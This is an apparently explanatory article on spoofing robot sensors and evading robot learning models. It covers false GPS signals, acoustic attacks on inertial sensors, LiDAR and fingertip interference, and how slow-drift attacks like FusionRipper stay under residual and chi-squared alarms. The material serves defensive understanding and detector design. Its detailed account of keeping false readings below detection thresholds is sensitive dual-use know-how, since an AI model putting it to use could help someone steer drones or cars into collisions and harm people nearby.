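# Subtle sensor spoofing and model evasion against robots, and why they are hard to detect

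## How does a robot use its sensors, and what watches for false readings?

Robots use sensor measurements to control their movement. A drone works out its position from satellite signals, its own acceleration and air pressure, and a robot arm locates a cup in a camera image. An attacker can move a robot without breaking into its software, through sensor spoofing or model evasion. Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor a false physical signal that it reports as a genuine measurement. Model evasion means changing the input to the trained model that interprets the measurements, while it runs, so that it gives a wrong output.

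*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2013 demonstration outside the laboratory that used false GPS signals to take control of a yacht worth millions. (GPS is one of several satellite navigation systems, collectively called GNSS.) Spoofing is hard to detect because even working sensors are always slightly wrong, and a robot that stopped at every discrepancy would never reach its destination.

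### From a satellite reading to a motor

*SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a review of spoofing attacks on robotic vehicles, divides a vehicle's software into perception, planning and control. Perception uses raw data to estimate the vehicle's state and surroundings, planning chooses what to do next, and control drives the motors.

When a drone hovers in place, its satellite receiver sends a latitude and a longitude to the state estimator, the software that combines sensor readings and a motion model into a best guess of position, speed and orientation. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, a series of controllers then uses this estimate, as PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show. The position controller compares the estimated position with the intended one and outputs a target velocity. The velocity controller turns the velocity error into an acceleration, which the software converts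 into a tilt and a thrust. The attitude controller turns the tilt error into a rotation rate, and the rate controller corrects the error in that rate. Finally, a mixer divides the resulting command among the motors, as Grob and Bresciani (2020) show in *Overview of multicopter control from sensors to motors*. In ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, the step from angle error to motor command runs 400 times a second on a common flight computer, according to ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control*.

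These controllers work from the estimate, not the satellite reading itself, so they respond to an error in the estimate as they would to a drone that really is out of place. If the estimate is two metres east of the drone's true position, the position controller flies the drone two metres west of where it should be, even though every controller in the chain is working correctly.

Both autopilots use a Kalman filter as the state estimator, in an "extended" version that copes with non-linear motion. A Kalman filter predicts the next reading and then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* describes the cycle in plain words. The prediction comes from the inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures rotation rates and accelerations. The filter adds up the rotation rates to get orientation, the accelerations to get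 velocity, and the velocity to get position. Small errors add up too, and after a few seconds the predicted velocity and position are too far out to use. Other sensors have to supply the correction:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}_{\text{pred}} + K\,r, \qquad r = z - h(\hat{x}_{\text{pred}})$$

Here $\hat{x}_{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted state, $z$ is the new reading, and $h$ converts a state into the reading the sensor should give in that state. The residual $r$, also called the innovation, is the actual reading minus the expected one. The gain $K$ sets how much of the residual goes into the new estimate. Suppose the filter predicts that the drone is 10.0 metres north of its starting point, the receiver reports 10.5 metres, and the gain is 0.2. The residual is then 0.5 metres, and the new estimate is 10.1 metres.

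The gain rises when the filter's uncertainty about its prediction is large compared with the sensor's expected noise, and falls when that uncertainty is small. When the filter estimates several quantities, the gain is a matrix, so a residual in one of them also changes the estimates of the others. ArduPilot's filter, for example, uses GPS position readings to correct its estimates of velocity, angles and gyroscope drift as well as position. This helps when the readings are true, but false readings spread error to all of these estimates.

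### Why the residual is never zero

Guo and colleagues write down the standard model of a mobile robot in two lines:

$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_{k-1}) + \zeta_{k-1}, \qquad z_k = h(x_k) + \xi_k$$

The state $x_k$ follows from the previous state and the command $u_{k-1}$, plus a disturbance $\zeta$ such as a gust or a slipping wheel. The reading $z_k$ follows from the state, plus measurement noise $\xi$. No filter can predict either noise term, so a residual remains even when nothing is wrong. In a flight log that ArduPilot gives as an example of good data, the GPS position residuals stay within about half a metre either side of zero. Barometer residuals are rougher: transients of around two metres are common during sudden manoeuvres, partly because the airflow over the sensor changes. (The log comes from an early version of the filter, since replaced, on which the present one builds.)

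A sensor attack adds a falsification $d_k$ to the reading, so that $z_k = h(x_k) + d_k + \xi_k$. The estimator receives only the sum. A large $d_k$ stands out, but one no bigger than the usual noise is very hard to tell from that noise in a single reading, so a detector has to look for a pattern over many readings or find a second source of information.

### The second route: from image straight to movement

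Many newer robots replace a chain like the drone's with a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a large model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the policy as $\pi(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t)$. It takes the images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ and the robot's own joint readings $q_t$, and outputs a "chunk" $A_t$ of future actions. Large VLA models compute at a few hertz, but the robot needs commands at tens of hertz, so each computation has to supply several movements.

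*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which a two-armed robot has one camera above the workspace and one on each wrist. The software shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, and the policy outputs 25 steps at a time, each with 14 target values for the joints and grippers. One set of images can therefore determine up to 25 successive movements of both arms.

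In 2022, Xu and colleagues left such systems out of their review because they considered them mostly academic and not ready for commercial use. That judgement is out of date. Kadam and Parsa cover 89 works up to October 2026 and report that robots running proprietary models now clean homes that were not in the models' training data.

The important difference for detecting attacks is that the drone's estimator produces a residual as a by-product, while a VLA policy usually does not. Of the 22 models that Kadam and Parsa compare in detail, only two predict future observations. The rest output movements without forecasting the next image, so there is no prediction to compare with the actual image. Most also take in only the current moment and keep no record of earlier scenes. The joint readings are still available, but they confirm only that the arm went where the policy sent it, not that the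 policy picked the right place.

### What an attacker has to reach

Sensor spoofing and model evasion have three neighbours, and the access that each attack requires is the easiest way to keep them apart.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns a signal, so that the sensor gives no usable reading | A position within range of the sensor |
| Sensor spoofing | The physical signal that reaches the sensor | A position within range of the sensor |
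| Model evasion | The input of a trained model while it runs | The scene in front of the camera, or the data on their way to the model |
| Backdoor | The model itself, before use, so that it misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears | The training data or the finished model, then a way to show the trigger |
| Software intrusion | Code, settings or messages inside the robot | A network link or a physical connection to its computers |

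Xu and colleagues assume that a spoofer can only alter the vehicle's surroundings or interfere with its sensor data, and cannot install anything on the vehicle or change its settings. The attacks work from more than five metres away on all the sensors they reviewed except ultrasonic distance sensors. Satellite navigation is vulnerable because the receiver cannot authenticate ordinary GPS signals.

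Jamming needs similar access but is much less useful to the attacker. Xu and colleagues exclude it because it blocks data crudely, offers no fine control over where the vehicle goes, and is generally easy to detect. A false signal is harder to notice than a missing one because it arrives on time and in the right format.

The literature does not agree on where spoofing ends and model evasion begins. Xu and colleagues count a sticker on the road as camera spoofing. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI*, place attacks on models in the digital domain and spoofing in the physical one, which leaves a printed sticker somewhere between the two. It is more useful to classify attacks by where the error arises. A transmitter that imitates a satellite causes a false reading in the receiver, whereas a camera that photographs a sticker produces an accurate image, which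 the model then misinterprets. The sticker is therefore model evasion by physical means, and a check on whether the camera is working properly will find no fault.

Backdoors need access much earlier. An attacker can plant one through data poisoning, which means adding malicious examples to the training set. Some robot policies are trained on data from many sources. According to Kadam and Parsa, the model SmolVLA learned from 22,900 recorded episodes in 481 datasets contributed by a community of users. Any contributor to such a pool could in principle tamper with it. Software intrusion is the most familiar of the five. Guo and colleagues cite remote break-ins to a Jeep Cherokee and to Tesla cars that reached the steering and the pedals. Such an intruder can issue commands directly and has little need to fool a sensor.

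The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the American standards institute, treats an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as separate dimensions. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model's internals. Xing and colleagues define a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Full knowledge is easier to get than it sounds, because PX4, ArduPilot and several leading VLA policies are open for anyone to study.

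### Three meanings of "subtle"

Writers often call these attacks subtle, which can mean at least three things. It can mean that the change is physically small, such as a false position that is off by half a metre or an altered patch that takes up a few per cent of the image. It can mean that the false readings are statistically close to normal, so a given detector can barely tell them from true ones. Or it can mean that a person nearby would not notice the attack.

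How abnormal a false reading looks depends on the sensor as well as the size of the error. In ArduPilot's example log, a false shift of two metres in the GPS position would be four times the normal band, but the same shift in the barometric height would be unremarkable during a sharp manoeuvre.

The attacks a person would notice are not always the ones a monitor detects. Xu and colleagues rated each spoofing technique by whether the victim could recognise it. They classed stickers, objects in the road and sound aimed at an IMU as noticeable, and false GPS signals as not noticeable. These ratings are their own classification, not the result of tests on observers. A monitor on residuals catches a satellite position that suddenly jumps by a hundred metres, even though nobody on the pavement could perceive the jump. Everyone in the street can see a printed sign that misleads a vehicle's camera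 model, but a monitor that compares sensor readings does not flag it because none of the readings is false. The camera records the sign accurately, and the wheels, the IMU and the satellite receiver all agree about where the vehicle is.

So "undetectable" is an incomplete claim until somebody says by whom, or by which detector.

### Residual monitors, consistency checks and their errors

Automatic defences fall into two groups. Statistical monitors raise an alarm when the residuals are too large or too persistent to be ordinary noise. Consistency checks test whether two sources of information about the same thing agree.

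The simplest statistical monitor is already built into the autopilot. PX4 applies a "gate" to every sensor, and its filter discards any reading whose residual exceeds a set number of standard deviations. PX4 logs the residual as a fraction of that limit. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* uses the same scale, on which a value above 1 means rejection and good sensors typically stay below 0.3 in flight. Slow attacks exploit the wide margin that normally remains below the limit.

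PX4 can check its sensors for consistency by running several copies of its estimator side by side, each with a different combination of IMU and compass, and switching to the one whose data agree best. It can also compare the estimated vertical speed with how fast the range finder's distance to the ground is changing. These checks are less useful when the sources aren't independent. For example, two satellite receivers on one drone will agree if the same false signal reaches both.

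Guo and colleagues point out that if an attacker corrupts two of three sensors in the same way, a majority vote discards the good one. Their detector therefore also checks the sensors against a prediction based on the robot's commands and known dynamics. In 20 experiments on a small wheeled robot, false alarm and missed attack rates each averaged below 1%, and detection took 0.40 seconds or less on average, as long as at least one of the three sensors remained uncorrupted. These are good results for a fixed set of scenarios that included interference, spoofing and physical damage, but they don't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who shapes the false readings to pass it.

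Every such check can raise an alarm when there is no attack, at a frequency called its false-alarm rate, or fail to raise one during an attack, which is a missed detection. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and a receiver delivers five readings a second. A gate at three standard deviations then rejects a good reading about once every 74 seconds, and a gate at five standard deviations about once every four days. But a false offset of three standard deviations has an even chance of tripping the narrower gate on its first reading, and roughly one chance in 44 of tripping the wider one. Detectors that accumulate evidence over many readings can achieve a better balance between the two errors, but they still have to trade one for the other. Real noise also doesn't follow a bell curve as neatly, as the barometer shows,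 which pushes designers towards wider gates.

False alarms also cause harm. A filter that rejects its satellite readings falls back on other sensors, and if it has only the IMU, its position estimate soon becomes useless. If PX4's filter rejects satellite readings for a long time, its default mode, which assumes that GNSS is generally reliable, eventually resets the position to the satellite reading if it has no other source of position. An alternative mode, for places where operators expect to lose GNSS, avoids the reset while other sensors can still supply an estimate. Neither mode helps if the false signal is present when the drone starts up. According to PX4's documentation, the software cannot detect the false signal then because it has no earlier estimate to compare it with, so the operator has to notice that the position on the map is wrong.

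## How does a small false reading become a large movement?

A position error of half a metre would do a delivery drone little harm if it stayed that small. Large movements occur because the software adds up false readings over time, steers by them, compares them with thresholds, and sometimes rejects true readings that disagree with them. How large the movement becomes depends partly on how the attacker introduces the false reading, since some physical methods let the attacker choose the error precisely and others do little more than shake the sensor.

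### Physical routes into the sensor

A satellite receiver computes its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. Each signal carries a message giving the satellite's position and the time of transmission. As Xu and colleagues explain, a spoofer gets the receiver to lock on to imitation signals by making them stronger than the real ones, then alters either their apparent travel times or their messages. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a change of a few nanoseconds moves the computed position by about a metre. The attacker can therefore choose the size and direction of the error.

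Inertial sensors receive no outside signal that an attacker could imitate. The gyroscopes and accelerometers in small robots contain a tiny mass on springs, and a circuit measures how far motion displaces the mass. Sound near the resonant frequency of the springs displaces it too. *Siren Song* (2025), a study of acoustic attacks on virtual-reality and similar headsets, models the measured acceleration as a sum:

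$$\hat{s}(t) = s(t) + A_0\, s_a(t)$$

Here $s(t)$ is the true acceleration, $s_a(t)$ is the oscillation that the sound causes, and $A_0$ is the fraction of that oscillation that reaches the sensor. When the robot's software adds up readings over time, a pure oscillation contributes almost nothing because its positive and negative halves cancel, but a constant bias accumulates. The oscillation becomes a lasting bias only through a weakness in the electronics. If the converter samples the signal too slowly, it can catch the vibration at nearly the same point of every cycle, much as a film can show a spinning wheel standing still. An amplifier that distorts strong signals can also leave a constant false reading.

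Sound can also make a whole camera point the wrong way. In *Banshee* (2026), researchers used it to turn a commercial drone's gimbal, the motorised mount that steadies the camera, in a consistent direction. They aimed to make the tracking software follow the wrong target.

Even a camera with no stabilisation is sensitive to vibration. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) fixed an ordinary webcam to a loudspeaker and filmed 100 photographs on a monitor while the speaker played steady tones. They then ran the object detector YOLO11 on the recordings. In two narrow frequency bands, probably resonances of the camera's housing, the share of detections with at least 50% confidence fell by nearly 10%, and average confidence fell by over 7%. The detector missed some objects, mislabelled others and reported a few that were not there. In one recording, it missed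 a group of zebras and labelled part of the road as a person.

These losses are modest, even though the conditions favoured the attacker because the vibration passed from speaker to camera without crossing any air. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues expect low-pitched sound to carry further than the ultrasound used in earlier work, but they did not test it at a distance, and no robot acted on the images. The earlier ultrasonic attack, which Ji and colleagues published in 2021, was much more effective at short range. It disturbed the sensors that control image stabilisation, so the camera compensated for motion that had not happened. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues report that this made object detectors fail almost every time.

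LiDAR measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. An attacker with a laser can send a false echo after a chosen delay, and every ten nanoseconds of delay puts the false point 1.5 metres further away. However, *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers, notes that spoofers can inject only a limited number of points within a narrow angle, and that newer LiDARs have countermeasures. Creating a false object less than five metres from a modern sensor remains difficult.

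Touch sensors are the newest target. Many robot fingertips contain Hall-effect sensors, which turn a magnetic field into a small voltage. Pressure on the fingertip changes the field, and the software converts the voltage into a force. Electromagnetic interference can induce voltages in the same circuit, which the software also converts into a force. In *Phantom Force*, Kong, Zhang and Chau (2026) pressed calibration weights onto a commercial fingertip sensor and trained a classifier to identify each weight from the readings. They then repeated the measurements with an emitter less than a centimetre from the sensor. The force reading rose to 9.2 times its true size on average, and the classifier's precision and recall fell from about 0.95 to zero. The abstract reports a 65-degree shift in the force's direction, while the results table gives a mean cosine of 0.56, which corresponds to about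 56 degrees. The figures may differ because an average of angles need not match the angle of an average cosine.

This error was large but uncontrolled. The standard deviation of the amplification was 8.9, almost as large as the mean, so the readings were erratic. To show how a robot might respond, Kong and colleagues simulated a gripper that holds an object with a steady force of about 35 newtons while its force reading suddenly drops to nearly zero. They argue that a controller would tighten the grip to avoid dropping the object, and might crush it. But in the physical experiment the reading mostly rose, which would tend to make a controller loosen its grip. The study shows that interference can corrupt touch readings at very close range, but not yet that an attacker can choose what the hand does.

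### Errors that add up

Because the software adds up IMU readings, a constant error in acceleration becomes a velocity error that grows in proportion to time, and a position error that grows with the square of time. For an accelerometer bias $b$, the position error after $t$ seconds is

$$e(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

A gyroscope bias causes a larger position error in the long run than an accelerometer bias because the software integrates it one more time. The bias produces a growing tilt error, which makes the software count part of gravity as horizontal acceleration. For small tilt angles, the position error after $t$ seconds is $\tfrac{1}{6}\,g\,\omega\,t^3$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $\omega$ is the bias in radians per second.

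A small heading error can take a vehicle off course even if the vehicle does not add up inertial readings to estimate its position. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second covers 600 metres in a minute. If its heading is wrong by one degree throughout, it ends up $600 \times \sin 1° \approx 10.5$ metres to one side of its intended path. If the error instead grows steadily from zero to one degree over that minute, the vehicle ends up about 5 metres off course.

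| Constant error, with nothing to correct it | Growth of the position error | After 10 seconds | After 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False position of 1 m | None | 1 m | 1 m |
| Heading wrong by 1° at 10 m/s | Proportional to time | 1.7 m | 10.5 m |
| Accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s² | Square of time | 0.5 m | 18 m |
| Gyroscope bias of 0.01° per second (tilt) | Cube of time | 0.3 m | 62 m |

The accelerometer bias in the table is about a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, and the gyroscope bias tilts the estimate by only 0.6 degrees after a minute. Either bias would be hard to detect in a single reading. The gyroscope bias causes the least error of any in the table at first, but the most by the end.

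An attacker who uses a false satellite position has to increase its error, because the error doesn't grow by itself. The attacker can do this slowly, since even a small residual at each step moves the estimate a little.

### A controller that cancels a false error

If a false reading places the hovering drone two metres east of its target, the drone flies two metres west. Its estimated position then matches the target, so the controller calculates an error of zero and nothing in the control loop indicates a problem.

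A better controller does not help. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, point out that a self-driving car corrects its lateral position about 100 times a second. The car can therefore closely follow a false position that changes over several seconds. Obstacle detection may not help either, because in the designs they studied, localisation alone determines whether the car is in its lane. A car can leave the road while its obstacle detection works perfectly.

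### Small shifts across a threshold

Some errors have a large effect without growing, because they change a decision. A drone whose software forbids flight over an airport has to land if its measured position shifts from one metre outside the boundary to one metre inside. Xu and colleagues cite attacks that used false GPS positions to force commercial drones down this way. They also cite an attack on traffic-light recognition. The car's software uses its position to choose where in the image to look for the relevant light, so a false position can make it read the wrong light and drive through a red one.

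Learned policies also have such boundaries, although nobody programmed them explicitly. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, studied a drone policy trained by trial and error to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. The policy takes a depth image and the distance and direction to the target, which the software computes from the drone's estimated position. These few numbers enter the network directly, after many layers have condensed the image, so they strongly influence the action. Near an obstacle, the image may push the policy towards turning away while the target direction pushes it towards going straight on. A small change in the target direction can then make the policy choose the wrong action.

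A small position error changes the computed direction more when the target is close. A sideways error of one metre turns the direction by 0.6 degrees when the target is 100 metres away, and by 11 degrees when it is five metres away. Jung and colleagues found that false positions within the range that PX4 accepts as ordinary sensor error could still cause collisions. They assumed that the attacker can estimate what the drone's depth camera records, which would be difficult in an unfamiliar place.

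A false reading in one machine can affect another. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated a swarm in which spoofing shifted one drone's position by 5 to 10 metres and caused its neighbour to hit an obstacle.

### When the false source takes over

An estimator uses a threshold to reject readings that are too far from its prediction, but in some circumstances this test helps the attacker.

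Self-driving cars combine GPS with other sources, and many engineers expected this fusion to defeat spoofing because no single sensor controls the result. Shen and colleagues tested this on the fusion software of Baidu Apollo, a production-grade driving system. The software is a Kalman filter that takes in 200 IMU readings, one GPS position and five LiDAR positions each second. The LiDAR positions come from matching laser scans to a stored map. The filter's position estimate is normally off by about 5 centimetres. A chi-squared test screens out implausible readings by comparing the squared residual, the difference between a reading and the filter's prediction, with its normal variance.

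Researchers first assumed an attacker with every advantage. For each ten-second window of a four-minute recorded drive, they searched for the false GPS positions that would push the vehicle's estimated position furthest sideways. In 76% of the windows, even the best attack moved the estimate less than the 0.9 metres needed to leave a local road. Fusion usually limited the error because the first false reading could move the estimate by at most 6 centimetres, and five LiDAR corrections arrived before the next one. In 14% of the windows, however, the error exceeded two metres and grew exponentially.

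A simplified version of their derivation shows why the windows differ. It leaves out the car's motion and any natural disagreement between the LiDAR and the filter. Let $e_k$ be the error just after a false GPS reading, $\delta_{k+1}$ the next false offset, and $K_G$ and $K_L$ the gains for GPS and LiDAR. Then

$$e_{k+1} = (1-K_G)(1-K_L)^5\, e_k + K_G\,\delta_{k+1}$$

The factor $(1-K_L)^5$ is the share of the error that survives five LiDAR corrections. If each correction removes 30% of the error, about 17% survives. If each removes only 5%, about 77% survives. Now suppose the false GPS position stays one metre to the side. With a LiDAR gain of 0.3 and a GPS gain of 0.1, the error settles at 12 centimetres. With a LiDAR gain of 0.05 and a GPS gain of 0.3, it settles at 65 centimetres. (These gains are illustrative, not Apollo's.)

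The gains depend on uncertainty, so the filter gives LiDAR less weight when the map matching is poor and GPS more weight when the filter's own estimate is uncertain. As the estimate moves away from the true position, the correct LiDAR positions get further from the estimate, until the chi-squared test rejects them as outliers. The test measures distance from the estimate because the true position is not available to the software. After that, GPS is the only source of position, and the attacker can move the estimate as far as desired. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

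Their statistical analysis supports the explanation. The odds of a take-over were about 21 times higher when the filter's uncertainty was high at the start, and about 12 times higher when the LiDAR's was high. The IMU readings had no significant effect. On an artificial drive with noise-free sensors, the best attack moved the estimate by at most 8 centimetres. Ordinary noise and imperfect map matching create the opportunity, which an attacker can neither cause nor observe directly.

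In the FusionRipper attack, a vehicle follows the target and watches its position in the lane while the attacker keeps the false offset small. Unusual drift suggests that the filter has entered a weak period, and the attacker then increases the offset rapidly. On six recorded drives, with two minutes available, the attack shifted the position estimate far enough to send the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and far enough to send it into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. On the Apollo drive, random offsets achieved the off-road shift in only 3.7% of attempts and the oncoming-lane shift in only 0.2%.

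These rates are higher than the 14% of windows in which the weakness appeared, mostly because the attacker can wait for a weak window. Two minutes contain twelve ten-second windows, and if each independently had a 14% chance of being weak, at least one would be weak 84% of the time.

The headline success rates also come from using the best attack settings for each drive, chosen after trying many combinations. When the settings came from other drives, average success fell to 84% for leaving the road and 81% for entering the oncoming lane. All the tests used recorded data or simulation, and no real car left its lane. Five of the six recordings lacked the map that LiDAR matching needs, so the researchers substituted perfect LiDAR positions, which should have made the attack harder. Including Apollo's controller in the test hardly changed the success rate on the one recording with the map.

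Apollo was the only production-grade fusion system they could obtain. They also tested two general robotics filters, one designed for drones, whose ordinary errors reached one to two metres. On these, even random offsets would have taken the car off the road in more than 95% of attempts. An attacker may therefore not need patience to divert cheaper robots with less accurate estimators. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) still lists FusionRipper and a later attack, Ghost Navigator, among the dangers to fused positioning.

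### The paths from sensor to action

Xu and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and sorted the attacks into seven paths through a robot's software, each leading from a false reading to a wrong movement. GPS spoofing of a car's lane position follows one of these paths.

| What the false reading corrupts | What goes wrong next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own motion | Control | False IMU data destabilise a drone and bring it down |
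| The robot's own position | The next manoeuvre | A false position in a no-fly zone forces a drone to land |
| The robot's own position | The whole route | Small, continuous GPS shifts lead a car to a wrong destination |
| The surroundings | The next manoeuvre | A false obstacle makes a car brake hard |
| The surroundings | The long-term goal | A hidden voice command sets a new destination |
| The robot's own motion | The camera image, then the manoeuvre | False IMU data trigger needless motion compensation, and the blurred image misleads the object detector |
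| The robot's own position | The part of the image that the software examines, then the manoeuvre | A car obeys the wrong traffic light |

The last two paths go through the robot's software more than once, because the first error changes what another sensor records or how the software uses that sensor's data. These attacks are hard to diagnose by inspecting one sensor at a time. In the sixth path, for example, the blurred image looks like a camera problem, although the false signal entered through the IMU. The review found only three papers on attacks of this kind.

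Xu and colleagues then listed every route data could take from a sensor to a final movement, and found 44. Combining these with the known spoofing techniques gave 103 possible attacks. Researchers had already carried out 26 of them, leaving 77 unexplored.

The figure of 77 counts combinations in a model, not demonstrated attacks, and many repeat one idea with a different sensor. If we ignore the choice of sensor, the 44 routes reduce to 14 patterns. The reviewers judged most of the 77 easy to carry out with existing techniques. For the doubtful cases, they built two prototypes and tested them on recorded driving data and in a simulator. The list is a good guide to where defenders have not looked, but it doesn't measure how many ways there are to make a real robot crash.

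An error also doesn't always pass between two connected modules. Zhang and colleagues added conditions to each link, such as how precise the error is, how many successive readings it affects and how close to the vehicle it appears. Their LiDAR example shows errors both dying out and growing. A false car has to appear very close to trigger hard braking directly, and current spoofers struggle to put one there. A false car at medium range that seems to move across several frames is more feasible. The tracking software follows it, the prediction software extends its path into the victim's lane, and the planner brakes for a collision it expects soon, so the spoofer doesn't need to create a nearby object.

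With these conditions in place, Zhang and colleagues identified 12 overlooked attacks and tested several of them. Their count is not directly comparable with the earlier 77 because the two reviews define an attack differently. Their main warning, that success against one component is not evidence of harm to the whole vehicle, applies to both reviews. The webcam and fingertip experiments have so far tested only individual components.

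### What keeps an error small

Whether an error grows or settles depends on how much of it survives each step. If a fraction $a$ survives and each false reading adds $c$, then

$$e_{k+1} = a\,e_k + c$$

If each step multiplies the existing error by $a$ and then adds $c$, the error levels off at $c/(1-a)$ when $a$ is less than 1. For example, if 90% of the error carries over and each step adds one centimetre, the error levels off at ten centimetres. When $a$ equals 1, the error grows without limit, and when $a$ is greater than 1, it grows exponentially.

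Other sensors reduce $a$ by supplying true corrections, as the LiDAR did in most of Apollo's windows. They help most when the fusion doesn't already depend on them. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared the fused position with lane markings that a camera detected separately. On recorded drives, this check caught every FusionRipper attack without a false alarm, and the car stopped within its lane. The check needs visible markings, but only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal on stretches of road without them.

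A second source of information only helps if it is accurate enough for the task. A sideways error of less than half a metre can take a car out of its lane. Detectors that predict a vehicle's position from its commands have protected small robots well, but Shen and colleagues found that one did little better than guessing on a car, where motion at speed is harder to model and smaller errors are dangerous. The predictions also drift, so they cannot replace a lost sensor for long.

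In some tasks, the error can grow only so far. An industrial arm usually measures each joint angle directly rather than adding up accelerations. If one angle is wrong by a degree, a gripper one metre from that joint is off by about 17 millimetres, whether the arm has worked for a minute or a day. An error of that size can still ruin a grasp or make the arm strike someone's hand.

Stable dynamics can also limit the effect of a false reading. A slow wheeled robot that receives one false speed reading may lurch and then recover, because friction damps the disturbance. A quadcopter's tilt isn't naturally damped in this way, and it stays level only through constant corrections based on its gyroscope readings, so false rotation readings can make it crash before any position error has built up.

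A shorter attack gives errors less time to add up and the attacker fewer opportunities. Cutting FusionRipper's attack time from two minutes to 30 seconds lowered its average success rate across the six drives from above 95% to somewhat over 75%. Time matters much more when errors grow with its square. With the accelerometer bias in the earlier table and nothing to correct it, a drone that crosses a car park in 20 seconds accumulates two metres of error, while one that surveys a field for ten minutes accumulates 1.8 kilometres.

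## Why do alarms on prediction errors miss slow attacks?

Monitors often miss an attack that takes a minute to move a drone 30 metres, even though they receive hundreds of readings in that time. Most of them check the size of the residual, the gap between prediction and reading, and a slow attack can succeed without a large one. The estimator follows the false readings, so its predictions move with the attack and the gap stays small.

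### A drone that drifts half a metre per second

Suppose a drone's only position reference is a satellite receiver that delivers 10 readings a second. Without an attack, the residuals are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 metre. The filter gain is 0.1, so each reading moves the estimate by a tenth of the residual. An alarm fires when a residual exceeds 3.29 metres in either direction. Noise alone triggers it about once every 1,000 readings, or every 100 seconds.

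An attacker now moves the false position east at a steady 0.5 metres per second, or 5 centimetres between readings. The estimate lags behind until the residual averages 0.5 metres. Corrections then also average 5 centimetres (a tenth of 0.5 metres), so the estimate keeps pace with the false position. After a minute, the estimate is about 30 metres from the robot's true position.

The half-metre shift adds to the usual noise, so a residual trips the alarm when the noise exceeds 2.79 metres to the east or 3.79 metres to the west. The attack therefore raises the chance of an alarm from 0.1% to 0.27% per reading, and the chance of at least one alarm in a minute from 45% to 80%. An operator who already gets alarms in nearly half of ordinary minutes will learn little from one more.

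No operator would put up with that many false alarms, so real thresholds are higher. Limiting false alarms to one a day would require a threshold of about 4.9 metres. At that threshold, the same attack would trigger an alarm about once every four hours.

### What the standard tests add up

This alarm is the simplest case of the chi-squared test. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, define the test for any number of measurements:

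$$z_k = r_k^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1} r_k, \qquad \text{alarm if } z_k > \alpha$$

Here $r_k$ is the list of residuals at step $k$, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance in normal operation, meaning how much each one varies and how they vary together. For a single measurement, $z_k$ is the squared residual divided by its variance, so the drone's threshold is $\alpha = 3.29^2 \approx 10.8$. With $m$ measurements and no attack, $z_k$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom, and the designer uses this distribution to choose the $\alpha$ that gives the desired false-alarm rate. The test uses only the current reading, so a thousand successive residuals of exactly 3 metres to the east would not trigger the alarm.

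The windowed version adds up the last $\ell$ values:

$$w_k = \sum_{i=k-\ell+1}^{k} z_i, \qquad \text{alarm if } w_k > \beta$$

Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017) show in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* that the threshold $\beta$ also comes from a chi-squared distribution, with $m\ell$ degrees of freedom. A window of one reading gives the ordinary test. The windowed test weights all readings in the window equally and ignores older ones.

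CUSUM, the cumulative-sum test, has no fixed window:

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + z_k - b), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_k > \tau$$

After an alarm, the sum restarts from zero. The allowance $b$ keeps ordinary noise from building up in the sum. Since $z_k$ averages $m$ when nothing is wrong, $b$ must be larger than $m$, and Murguia and Ruths prove that this is enough. The test uses every reading since the sum was last zero, which may be two or two hundred.

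The threshold $\tau$ is harder to choose, because no exact formula links it to the false-alarm rate. Murguia and Ruths divide the range from zero to $\tau$ into small steps and compute the probability of moving from each step to every other. They use these probabilities to estimate the average number of readings before a false alarm. The estimate approaches the exact value as the steps shrink.

Testing readings over a longer period helps little if the test discards the direction of each residual. The average of 100 independent residuals has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so a shift of 0.5 metres is five standard deviations from zero. An alarm on this 10-second average, also set at 3.29 standard deviations, detects the attack in 96% of windows. A windowed chi-squared test on the same 100 readings, with the same false-alarm rate, detects it in only about 9%, because squaring the residuals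 removes the signs that would reveal a steady drift. Without an attack, the squares add up to 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. The attack raises that average to only 125, and the alarm threshold is 149.

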